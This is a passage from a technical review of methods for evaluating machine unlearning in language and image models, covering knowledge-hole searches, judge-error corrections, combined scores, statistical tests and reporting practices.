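$N_{\text{ng}}$ measures how new the wording is, and $N_{\text{s}}$ measures how new the meaning is. $H$ measures the randomness of the writer $\pi$, and the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term penalises $\pi$ for moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The $\lambda$s and $\beta$ set the weight of each term.

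Ko and colleagues kept every question that scored 10 during training. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, and a final filter removed near-duplicates and trimmed the set to keep it varied. For RMU, this reduced 1,627 questions to 359 and then to 75. The adjacent questions went through the same checks for validity and overlap, which cut the number for RMU from 1,000 to 105.

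None of these filters checks whether the original model answers the question well. For three of the four methods, the original model averaged only about 6 out of 10 on the latent questions, so some of those questions probably don't meet the second condition.

### Results for four methods

Ko and colleagues used three of the methods to remove 50 harmful texts from Mistral-7B. The texts came from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and covered topics such as drugs and weapons. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set, and NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. LLMU uses gradient ascent and ordinary training, and trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. They ran each of these methods until the model stopped giving harmful answers to the forget-set prompts. For RMU, they used a released version of Zephyr-7B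 with hazardous biology knowledge removed.

The "adjacent" and "latent" columns show the percentage of answers that the judge gave 1 out of 10, the lowest score. The other columns show benchmark scores before and after unlearning.

| Method | Adjacent (%) | Latent (%) | MMLU (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 79.9 → 69.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
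| GAKL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 81.3 → 81.2 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

The original models gave lowest-quality answers to none of the adjacent questions and at most 1% of the latent ones. The paper's two headline figures, 75.2% and 98.7%, come from different methods, base models and forget sets, so no single model had both.

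The benchmarks missed most of RMU's damage but detected some of the harm from LLMU and GAKL. These two methods lowered scores on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, by 11 and 7 points respectively, and scores on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation, by more than a point. TruthfulQA scores rose for all three methods used on Mistral, but those methods also used its questions as their retain set.

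The models failed in different ways. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". When asked how to keep teeth healthy, the LLMU model produced a sentence about people eating raw fish. On the latent questions, LLMU's answers averaged 2.7 out of 5 for fluency but 1.1 for relevance, while the other methods scored below 1.3 on both. A test that detects only gibberish would therefore miss some of LLMU's failures.

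The latent questions for the three methods used on Mistral covered topics as varied as cooking, folklore and entertainment. RMU's questions stayed close to viruses and vaccines, so its high failure rate isn't evidence of damage to knowledge of distant subjects.

### Why 98.7% is not a failure rate

The latent set includes only questions that the unlearned model had already failed during the search, so a failure rate close to 100% was almost guaranteed. RMU failed 74 of its 75 questions (98.7%), but this isn't an estimate of how often it fails ordinary questions. A rate that high on ordinary questions would be hard to reconcile with its MT-Bench score of 6.96. We also can't conclude from the latent figures that RMU did more damage than NPOGD, because each method has its own set of questions.

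The adjacent figures are real failure rates, because nobody selected those questions by their results. GAKL's model failed 121 of the 161 questions. But the questions are built from terms in texts about drugs and weapons, and few questions from users resemble them.

The search also needs a control. Training the question writer against the original model would show how easily the same search can make an undamaged model fail, but Ko and colleagues don't report doing this. An evaluator who did could compare how many attempts it takes to find 100 failures in each model.

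The search found failures even where the adjacent questions showed almost no damage. Partway through unlearning with LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to 54% of the forget-set prompts. It scored 7.16 on the adjacent questions, compared with 7.26 for the original model, but averaged only 1.7 on the latent questions. The search may have detected early damage that the adjacent questions missed, or failures so rare that they hardly matter.

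The number of failed questions is also a poor measure of the number of faults. *ProbeLLM* distinguishes a failure case (a single bad answer) from a failure mode (a recurring pattern with a common cause). If hundreds of questions make a model repeat "here", all those failures could have one cause.

### Estimating how common the damage is

An evaluator can estimate how common the damage is by testing a random sample from the topics where the search found failures.

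1. Sort the latent questions into topics, such as cooking and folklore.
2. For each topic, collect questions without looking at the unlearned model's answers. Real users' questions are best.
3. Draw a random sample from each topic, have both models answer it, and count the holes.
4. Weight each topic by its share of real use.

If topic $k$ has weight $w_k$ and $h_k$ holes among $n_k$ sampled questions, the estimated prevalence is

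$$\hat p=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{h_k}{n_k}$$

Suppose cooking accounts for 80% of use and folklore for 20%, and the evaluator finds 4 holes in 200 cooking questions and 30 in 200 folklore questions. The estimated rate of holes, weighted by use, is $0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 15\%=4.6\%$, although 8.5% of the sampled questions were holes.

The result applies only to the topics where the search found failures. To estimate how common failures are across all use, the evaluator has to sample the remaining topics too. If 300 random questions reveal no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

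A model can also give different answers to the same question, so the evaluator should ask each question several times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for prompts that pass a few runs but are likely to fail if run more times.

### Errors by model judges

When damage is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce more false alarms than real detections. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a small set of answers that people have also labelled. Their formula rearranges the earlier one for image scorers to give the true share, here of bad answers:

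$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge labels bad, $q_1$ is the share of truly bad answers that it labels bad, and $q_0$ is the share of good answers that it labels good.

Suppose a judge calls 8% of 1,000 answers bad, catches 90% of the bad ones and passes 95% of the good ones. The corrected rate of bad answers is $0.03/0.85$, or about 3.5%, so more than half of the answers it called bad were good.

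The correction adds uncertainty. If people labelled 100 bad and 200 good answers to measure the judge's accuracy, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0% to about 7.5%. With 1,000 good answers labelled, it would narrow to about 1% to 6%. When damage is rare, most of the labelling effort should go to good answers, because the judge's mistakes on those distort the estimate most.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as $q_0+q_1-1$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers can make the worse model look better, as happened in one of Fiedler's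 comparisons. Gibberish from an unlearned model is probably easier to judge than the original model's fluent mistakes, so people should label answers from both models.

Ko and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to set the reward, filter the questions and grade the final answers, so the search could have learned to exploit that model's mistakes. To check their results, they repeated the LLMU experiment with training that changed all the weights, and used three OpenAI models as judges. Depending on the judge, the share of lowest-quality answers was 21% to 24% on the adjacent questions and 58% to 61% on the latent ones. The similar grades make a fault specific to GPT-4o mini less likely, but the three judges could make the same mistakes, and the paper reports no human check.

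The results varied much more between runs than between judges. The average adjacent score fell from 7.33 to 5.24, with a standard deviation of 2.05 after unlearning. The reported p-value of 0.016 matches a test that treats nine runs as independent, but those runs came from only three unlearned models. If most of the variation was between those models, a test with three data points would not reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

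### Two attempts at repair

Ko and colleagues tried two ways to repair the LLMU model. The first was to train it further on the holes they had found, using either ordinary training or a KL divergence loss, which measures how much two models' outputs differ.

The second approach started again from the original model, with 600 latent and 100 adjacent questions in the retain set alongside 117 from TruthfulQA. After unlearning, the researchers ran a new search, put the newly found questions in the retain set, and repeated the process for three rounds. The table shows harmful answers on the forget set and the share of lowest-quality answers on latent and adjacent questions. Each model was tested on a new set of latent questions.

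| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Adjacent (%) | New latent questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU before repair | 0 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| Further training, ordinary | 10 | 0 | 65.5 |
| Further training, KL | 90 | 0 | 15.0 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 87.1 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 65.2 | 94.9 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 27.6 | 91.7 |

Further training fixed the adjacent questions, but the model was trained on those same questions. A new search found fewer severe failures after the KL version of this training, but that version also brought back 90% of the harmful answers. Because the training questions were harmless, this is strong evidence that the removed and retained knowledge were entangled.

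Repeated unlearning kept the harmful answers out but was less effective at repairing the damage. In round 1, 62% of the 600 latent questions in the retain set still got the lowest score, down from 90%. The search also found new failures in every round. Because the search selects for failures, the table's last column can't show whether they became rarer or more common.

The adjacent questions give better evidence, since 61 of the 161 were not in the retain set. Subtracting the paper's published counts shows that lowest-quality answers to those 61 fell from 23 to 1 in round 1, so the repair carried over to new questions. But the failure rate across all adjacent questions jumped to 65% in round 2. Each round appears to be a single run, and the full-weight experiment showed that such runs can vary a lot, so the new retain set may not have caused the jump.

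Ko and colleagues use the term "onion effect" for the way new holes keep appearing. They recommend predicting, before unlearning, which knowledge is at risk, as *PreUnlearn* later tried to do.

### Open-ended answers and multiple choice

Ko and colleagues used open-ended questions because multiple choice can miss damage to a model's writing, as it did with PDU in SUITE. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats for 12 methods on WMDP biology. In one example, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both changed a correct B to an incorrect D, which by itself would suggest that they had only forgotten the fact. When they had to write an answer, NPO's model repeated "@nate" and RMU's produced an incoherent phrase.

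The researchers also compared the scores each model gave the four answer letters. NPO had lowered all four to similar levels, while RMU had mostly changed their order. They conclude that NPO and similar methods preserve multiple-choice performance about as well as RMU but do much worse on open-ended tests of arithmetic and following instructions. However, the same paper also reports a gap on multiple choice, with MMLU scores of 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU.

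An open-ended failure doesn't prove that knowledge is gone either. In WMDP++, ELM's model recovered most of its ability to answer safe biology questions once it saw solved examples. The knowledge behind many knowledge holes may also remain, since most of the latent answers were broken text. Some of the questions hardly test knowledge, such as one about what makes the model feel most alive.

Asking for the same fact in a multiple-choice question and an open-ended one helps to separate lost knowledge from damaged writing. If the model picks the right option but writes gibberish, unlearning has probably damaged its writing. If it fails both ways, the knowledge is more likely to be gone or inaccessible. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) provides a benchmark, ORT, with four formats for both the forget set and the retain test: plain questions, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank,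 and a format that makes the model produce the answer in different tokens from those in the training text.

Within each format, the scoring rule also matters. For multiple choice, an evaluator can pick either the letter or the answer text with the highest probability. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning an unlearned model restored accuracy to its original level when answers were scored by letter, but not when they were scored by text. For written answers, ROUGE scores measure how much of the wording matches a reference answer, so unimportant words can distort them. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives an example where a model that kept sensitive knowledge scored lower than one that had lost it.

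### Automated concept tests for image models

*Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for image models that finds test concepts for any target. A language model lists 10 concepts close to the target, repeats this three times in total, and removes duplicates. It then ranks the combined list by closeness three times, with the list shuffled before each ranking, and the tool averages the ranks and keeps the top 10. The original and unlearned models each generate 30 images per concept, and the tool compares the two sets using KID, a metric related to FID.

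After ESD or Receler removed "Formula 1 car" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the images changed more for concepts that the language model ranked closer to the target. The link was stronger when a more capable language model did the ranking. But with only 10 concepts, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. KID also measures how much the images changed, whether or not the change is damage.

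The lists also mix neighbours with parts of the target. For Van Gogh's style, two of the three language models listed *The Starry Night* first, although removing his style should remove that painting too. Counting its loss as damage would inflate the measured link between closeness and damage.

The expanded tool, autoeval-unlearning, addresses part of this problem. Mahan, Yeats and colleagues presented it in *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge* (2026), a paper from the Machine Unlearning for Vision workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR. The tool sorts related concepts into groups such as broader categories, siblings, attributes and things that often appear alongside the target. It also separates attributes unique to the target from shared ones. For example, a model unlearning *Star Wars* should forget lightsabers, which are unique to it,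 but keep spaceships, which are shared. A person still needs to check the sorting, because the tool also lists lightsabers among the things merely associated with *Star Wars*.

The tool can also test language models by generating questions and answers about each concept. When Mahan and colleagues added sibling concepts to the retain set for NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the other related concepts suffered little damage, but removal of the target became weaker. EraseBench's experiment with cats and tigers had a similar result.

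Unlike the search for knowledge holes, the tool does not use the unlearned model's failures to choose neighbouring concepts. A language model's list of concepts close to Pikachu might never include bananas. An adaptive version of the tool could start with a broad set of concepts and, if the unlearned model got worse at generating bananas, then test lemons and other yellow objects.

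## Comparing methods fairly

The ranking of unlearning methods in a table of results can depend as much on how the researchers combined and scaled the scores as on what each method did to the model. The published numbers are often detailed enough for a developer choosing between methods to redo the comparison.

### What a combined score hides

For EraseBench, Amara and colleagues combine efficacy, generality and sensitivity in a harmonic mean:

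$$\text{HM}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100-E}+\dfrac{1}{100-G}+\dfrac{1}{S}}$$

$E$, $G$ and $S$ are the accuracies on the target, its paraphrases and the similar concepts the model should keep. The formula subtracts $E$ and $G$ from 100 because lower is better for both. These are the results for visually similar objects.

| Model | 100 − efficacy | 100 − generality | Sensitivity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
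| Original | 13.5 | 9.8 | 85.0 | 16.0 |
| Receler | 91.9 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 77.6 |
| UCE | 58.2 | 31.7 | 82.7 | 49.3 |

Receler scores 28 points higher than UCE, although it lowered accuracy on neighbours by about 20 points and UCE lowered it by about 2. The score is a harmonic mean of three components, two of which measure removal. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest component, which for UCE is the 31.7 for paraphrases. If UCE had kept the original 85.0% accuracy on neighbours, its score would have risen only from 49.3 to 49.6. Receler's accuracy on neighbours could have fallen to 27% before its score dropped to UCE's level.

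The harmonic mean may suit a reader who cares mostly about removal, but it is a poor measure of side effects. Averaging the two removal components first would give removal and retention equal weight. Receler would then score 74.3 and UCE 58.2, shrinking the gap from 28 points to 16.

Other combined scores have different weaknesses. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) takes the geometric mean of four scores. Two compare the original and unlearned models' output on prompts that name or hint at the target, and both are zero if the target still appears. The other two measure how much the CLIP score and CMMD have worsened on 1,000 COCO captions. One very low score pulls the result down, so good removal can't make up for a collapse in image quality. But none of the four tests neighbouring concepts, so a model that can no longer generate tigers after unlearning cats could still score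 well. The result also falls to zero whenever CMMD doubles, however small it was to begin with.

A ratio can be even less stable. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) divides the drop in accuracy on the forget set by the product of the drops on the retained training data and the test data. Suppose a method lowers forget-set accuracy by 50 points and retained and test accuracy by 1 point each. The score is $0.5/(0.01\times0.01)=5{,}000$. If retained and test accuracy fall by half a point each, the score rises to 20,000. If they both rise by 1 point, the two minus signs cancel and the score is 5,000, the same as when they both fall by 1 point.

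A developer who needs a single ranking can set a minimum removal strength and rank the methods that meet it from least to most damaging.

### Correcting for guessing

Because guessing alone earns about 25% on a four-option test, a fall from 98% to 47% removes much more than half of what the model could do. The share of above-chance performance that survives is

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{s-c}{o-c}$$

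where $s$ is the unlearned model's score, $o$ the original model's and $c$ the score expected from guessing. For RMU on the safe boundary questions in WMDP++, this gives $(47-25)/(98-25)$, or about 30%. On MMLU, where accuracy fell from 58.7% to 57.6%, RMU kept about 97%.

The correction matters most when two tests have different starting scores. The original Zephyr-7B got 66% of the hazardous biology questions right and 98% of the boundary questions, so point losses on the two tests aren't comparable. The table shows Diamant and colleagues' rescaled results for that model.

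| Method | Hazardous biology kept (%) | Boundary questions kept (%) | MMLU kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 16 | 30 | 97 |
| ELM | 4 | 4 | 82 |
| NPO | 1 | 1 | 51 |
| SimNPO | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| OrthoGrad | 14 | 15 | 82 |

Models unlearned with ELM, NPO and OrthoGrad kept almost the same share of their safe knowledge as of their hazardous knowledge, which is difficult to see from the raw scores.

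The guessing score can differ from 25%. In the same experiments, the Llama-3-8B models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO both scored 24.67% on the hazardous questions when solved examples came first, probably because they gave the same letter every time. That score is close to 25%, but always answering C would score 44% on RippleBench. An evaluator should calculate the score for each constant answer before choosing $c$.

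### Baselines close to zero

Percentage changes exaggerate small differences when the original model could hardly do the task. Komaei Koma and colleagues report a 38.5% drop for UCE on GenEval's position task. The score fell from 0.033 to 0.020, which probably means from 13 correct pictures out of 400 to 8. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 1 point. Reliably detecting a real drop of this size would take about 2,500 pictures from each model.

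The choice of scale also changes which skills seem most fragile. These are the average losses across the 12 methods tested on GenEval.

| Skill | Original score | Loss in points | Loss as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.925 | 18.0 | 19.5 |
| Two objects | 0.351 | 12.9 | 36.8 |
| Colour | 0.707 | 15.1 | 21.3 |
| Position | 0.033 | 1.1 | 33.3 |
| Counting | 0.281 | 5.2 | 18.5 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues name position as one of the two skills that suffered most, but it lost the fewest points because it started with only 3.3. Neither result shows whether unlearning harms a model's ability to place objects. Testing that requires a base model that can already do so.

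Correcting for chance has the same weakness. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 41.8% on WMDP's cyber-security questions, about 17 points above chance, so each one-point change in its score changes the share of above-chance accuracy it retains by about 6 percentage points. Evaluators should report the original score and the raw counts beside any rescaled figure.

### Sampling error and paired tests

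RMU's 47 correct answers out of 100 are a sample from all the boundary questions someone could have written. For a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ questions, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 47 out of 100 it runs from 37.5% to 56.7%. After the correction for chance, RMU kept between 17% and 43% of the boundary knowledge, so its apparent advantage over the 16% it kept of the hazardous knowledge could be luck. The Wilson formula also behaves well near the extremes. For the original model's 98 out of 100 it gives 93.0% to 99.5%, while the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" would run past 100%.

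Comparing two separate intervals wastes information if both models answered the same questions. A paired test uses only the questions on which the models differ. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, tried to remove a small maths model's skill at three kinds of problem, including geometry. Their method, MAST, runs gradient ascent on only 96 of the model's attention matrices. After unlearning, the model solved 37 of the 150 target problems, down from 45. It failed eight problems it had solved before and solved no new ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability $2\times(1/2)^8=0.0078$, which is the p-value of the exact McNemar test. Treating the two results as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.3.

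The same approach works for damage, but a non-significant result doesn't prove there was none. On other kinds of maths problem, MAST's model solved 76 out of 200, down from 77. Zhou and colleagues describe this skill as preserved, yet their 95% interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 5. The original model solved 38.5% of these problems, so a 5-point loss would be about an eighth of its score. An evaluator claiming that a skill was preserved should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, then check that even the largest loss in the interval is smaller than that.

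For image models, pairing means giving both models the same prompt and random seed so that they start from the same noise. This removes only part of the random variation. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* shows sample pictures made this way in which other details of the scene changed along with the target.

### What counts as one observation

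An experiment with thousands of pictures can still be small if the pictures cover only a few unlearning targets. Amara and colleagues tested their question-answering scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether they tend to go in one direction. Their 6,246 prompt-picture pairs came from only four targets. Every picture generated after UCE removed "goat" comes from the same edited model, so a quirk of that edit affects all of them.

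The effective number of observations is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs per target and $\rho$ is the correlation between pairs with the same target. If the 6,246 pairs were spread evenly over the four targets, a correlation of just 0.05 would make them worth about 79 independent ones.

The right unit of observation depends on the claim. An evaluator can reasonably treat each picture as one observation to show that one edited model is worse than the original. But to claim that the method would also do damage when removing something else, the evaluator has to treat each removed target as one observation. With four targets, a two-sided signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.125, even if the scores fell for all four.

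WMDP++ has a milder version of the problem because its boundary questions are grouped into categories of four. If answers within a category had a correlation of 0.2, the interval around RMU's 47% would widen from about 10 points on each side to about 12.

### Means and worst cases

Ranking methods by their worst result instead of their mean can reverse the order. The table uses EraseBench's separate results for nine neighbours of the cat, the goat and the seal.

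| Method | Mean loss (points) | Worst loss (points) | Neighbour with the worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 14 | 62 | sheep |
| AdvUnlearn | 15 | 47 | sea lion |
| ESD | 22 | 42 | panther |
| MACE | 23 | 39 | panther |
| Receler | 56 | 82 | lynx |

Receler ranks last by both average and worst loss, but the other four methods rank in the opposite order by worst loss. A developer who must avoid losing any one concept completely might prefer MACE to UCE, even though MACE does more damage on average.

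However, the worst result out of many is partly due to chance. With 100 independent pictures per concept and an accuracy of about 85%, the worst of 40 unharmed neighbours would appear to lose about 11 points by chance. UCE's 62-point loss on sheep is far too large to be explained this way. For smaller losses, the evaluator should generate new pictures of the worst few neighbours and report the result from those pictures.

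### Repeated runs

A different random seed can produce a different unlearned model, so researchers often run a method several times and report the spread. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, show that this can miss most of the variation, because all the runs usually start from the same trained model. With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

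$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between trained models and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance between runs from the same model. More runs per model shrink only the second term.

They estimated both variances on small image classifiers, using 75 trained models and ten unlearning runs from each. When a method called UNSIR removed a whole class, the variance in forget-set accuracy averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs from the same model. Ten runs from one trained model would give a standard error of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten models would give 2.5. Another method, SSD, is deterministic, so repeating it on the same model gives an error bar of zero. But its accuracy on retained data had a standard deviation of about 10 points between trained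 models. Repeating a closed-form edit such as UCE on one model should also give an error bar of zero and hide any variation between trained models.

Lanyon and colleagues found the problem in language models too. They point out that training several starting models is feasible in a test like TOFU, where fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B took about ten minutes. A developer editing one particular released model has less need to test several starting models, since theirs is fixed, and variation between unlearning runs and between targets matters more.

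### Equal removal strength

A method can look harmless because it removes the target weakly. In the nudity experiment, SPM and EAP both lost 2.9% on the neutral rewrites, but SPM removed the target in only 59% of tests, compared with 93% for EAP. SPM would probably have done more damage if it had been made strong enough to match EAP's removal rate.

Four methods in that experiment were almost equally strong. UCE removed the target in 187 of the 200 tests, and EAP, SAFREE and ESD in 186 each. Their losses on the neutral rewrites were 1.8% for UCE, 2.9% for EAP, 9.2% for ESD and 12.1% for SAFREE. This supports the claim that UCE is gentler than ESD much more strongly than a comparison at different strengths would.

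Most methods have a setting that controls their strength. For ESD it is $\eta$. For *CE-SDWV* (2025), another method for image models, it is the number of directions treated as part of the concept. Raising that number removes more of the target but increases the risk to image quality. For methods that train the model, the learning rate or saved checkpoints can serve the same purpose. The evaluator runs each method at several strengths and plots damage against removal.

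Zhou and colleagues did this for MAST and for gradient ascent on all the weights. The original model solved 45 target problems, 77 other problems from the same benchmark and 188 from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The table shows how many fewer problems each model solved than the original, so a negative number means it solved more.

| Method | Learning rate | Target problems lost | Other problems lost | GSM8K problems lost |
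|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000007 | 45 | 70 | 175 |
| MAST | 0.000003 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| MAST | 0.000005 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| MAST | 0.000007 | 8 | −1 | 3 |
| MAST | 0.00001 | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| MAST | 0.000015 | 43 | 65 | 130 |

When both methods are compared at 17 target problems lost, MAST lost 6 of the other problems and gradient ascent would lose about 14, so MAST does better by about 8. The gradient-ascent figure is a linear interpolation between its two weaker settings. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the difference is 20 problems, but that comparison is less fair because MAST removed only about a third as many target problems as gradient ascent did.

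MAST's advantage is uncertain at stronger removal. Gradient ascent lost 23 target problems at its middle setting, and MAST has no setting that removes a similar number. Linear interpolation between MAST's two strongest settings would put its losses at that level of removal at about 20 other problems and 35 from GSM8K, compared with 21 and 16 for gradient ascent. This estimate may be badly wrong because the models collapse suddenly, and only another run between those settings could check it. The paper's claim that MAST does less damage throughout the useful range is therefore too strong for this model.

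The evidence from a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, is cleaner. The model still solved 33 target problems after one setting of gradient ascent and 32 after one setting of MAST. After MAST, it also solved 176 GSM8K problems, compared with 143 after gradient ascent, and 57 other problems, compared with 46.

Stronger removal can cause more damage even when the number of forget examples stays the same. On Qwen3.5-27B, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared two forget sets of 236 examples each, one of which included facts that support the target. With those facts, all five methods scored higher on removal and lower on unrelated knowledge. A version of NPO with a retain set looked the least harmful on the forget set without them, but it was also the weakest at removal.

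### Mixing old and new weights

Tuning every method to the same strength can take many runs, and small changes in settings sometimes have large effects. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, adjust the model after unlearning instead. They average the old weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ with the new weights $\theta$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta$$

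One way to compare unlearning methods is to blend the original model with each unlearned one, where $\alpha=0$ gives the original and $\alpha=1$ the unlearned model. Each method is evaluated at the largest $\alpha$ that keeps a chosen share of the original performance on retained data, and the methods are then compared on how much of the target is left.

Their measure for both is extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer as a prompt to complete the rest word for word. In a test on TOFU with Llama 2 7B, the original model scored 0.83 on retained data. The table shows the scores after mixing.

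| Authors removed | Method | Retained data (higher is better) | Target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gradient ascent | 0.754 | 0.133 |
| 1% | NPO | 0.738 | 0.254 |
| 5% | Gradient ascent | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| 5% | NPO | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| 10% | Gradient ascent | 0.702 | 0.492 |
| 10% | NPO | 0.777 | 0.370 |

Gradient ascent was better on both measures when removing 1% of the authors, and NPO was better on both when removing 10%. The result for 5% is less clear, because the mixing left gradient ascent with 94% of the original score on retained data and NPO with only 87%. Wang and colleagues also found that an older method, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, slightly outperformed NPO in the 5% test at the same retention. Some of the apparent progress of newer methods may therefore come from poor tuning of the older ones.

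The evaluator chooses the required share, and another value could change the ranking. *GRU* (2025) uses the same mixing at 85%, 90% and 95% retention, which shows whether a result depends on this choice. To study side effects, the evaluator can instead choose $\alpha$ for each method so that all methods remove the target equally well, then compare the damage to neighbours.

A fixed limit on damage also keeps a collapsed model from ranking first on removal alone. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) excludes models with a perplexity above 10 on retained text. In one test on GPT-2 Medium, the method with the least leakage of the target (38%) had a perplexity of 79. The next best leaked 47% and had a perplexity of 3.3. But the limit also excluded a model at 10.75, so the paper separately lists every result that no other method beats on both measures. Readers can use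 this list to apply a different limit.

All of these comparisons depend on how the evaluator measures removal. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) found that a model can pass standard forgetting tests and still hold the information.

### Keeping test prompts out of training

A method can appear to have few side effects because its retain set resembles the retain test. This may help explain how AdvUnlearn kept a good FID while its composition got much worse. Its default retain set is made up of COCO prompts, so its FID was measured on the kind of prompt it had trained on, whether or not the two sets shared any captions.

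Removing exact duplicates isn't enough to prevent this. If "a photo of a tiger" is in the retain set, "an image of a tiger" is hardly a new test. Evaluators should divide the data by concept, so that the prompts about tigers are either all in the retain set or all in the retain test. UCE's list of preserved concepts counts as a retain set for this purpose. Reporting protected and unprotected neighbours separately is also useful, because the gap between them shows how far the protection extends.

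Methods also differ in what data they need. RMU requires a retain set, but plain gradient ascent doesn't. If one method has a retain set full of neighbours and another has none, comparing them mostly measures the value of the data. *CALIBURN* (2026) marks in its results table which methods received retain data or other extra examples.

Test questions can also leak when evaluators choose settings using the scores they report, as Diamant and colleagues did with WMDP and MMLU. They tried 12 combinations of settings for OrthoGrad, and the best of 12 looks good partly by luck. For the other four methods on Zephyr-7B, they used weights released by other researchers, so the methods weren't tuned equally. They didn't use the boundary questions to choose settings, which makes those results more trustworthy. An evaluator can avoid both problems by tuning on a separate set of questions, giving every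 method the same number of attempts, and using the test questions only once.

### What to report

A conference checklist included in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) asks authors to explain what variation their error bars capture and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. A report on the side effects of unlearning needs that and the following:

- the original model's score on every test, with raw counts and the score expected from guessing
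- removal and damage as separate figures, even if there is also a combined score
- damage at several removal strengths, including the settings at which the model collapsed
- confidence intervals from paired comparisons, with the number of targets, concepts, prompts and seeds
- the worst-affected neighbours as well as the mean, retested with new samples
- the full retain set or preserve list for each method, and how the evaluator kept it apart from the test
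- how many settings the evaluator tried for each method, and which scores decided between them
- the prompts and outputs, so that others can score them again.

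## Checking whether test results hold in deployment

Even a careful evaluation covers only one version of a model and the prompts in the test. After release, people write their own prompts, sometimes in other languages or over long conversations. The developer may also remove more targets, fine-tune the model or compress it. Any of these changes could add to the damage from unlearning or hide it, and Amara and colleagues already judged the models in EraseBench not ready for deployment. Evidence on the effects of these changes is uneven, and for some there seems to be none.

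### Other prompts and other languages

A removal test can give very different results depending on where its prompts come from. For HUB's removal test, Moon and colleagues had a language model write varied, natural-sounding prompts and told it not to reuse a sentence template. Komaei Koma and colleagues took their 200 nudity prompts from I2P, which *Forget-It-All* (2026) describes as 4,703 real-world prompts. Many I2P prompts lead to nude images without explicitly describing nudity, while HUB's prompts describe unsafe content directly.

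The table compares the two tests for four methods. The HUB removal figures show how far the share of nude pictures fell from the original model's level, which was 51.5% for English prompts and 30.1% for prompts in other languages. The last column gives HUB's measure of damage to the words closest to the target.

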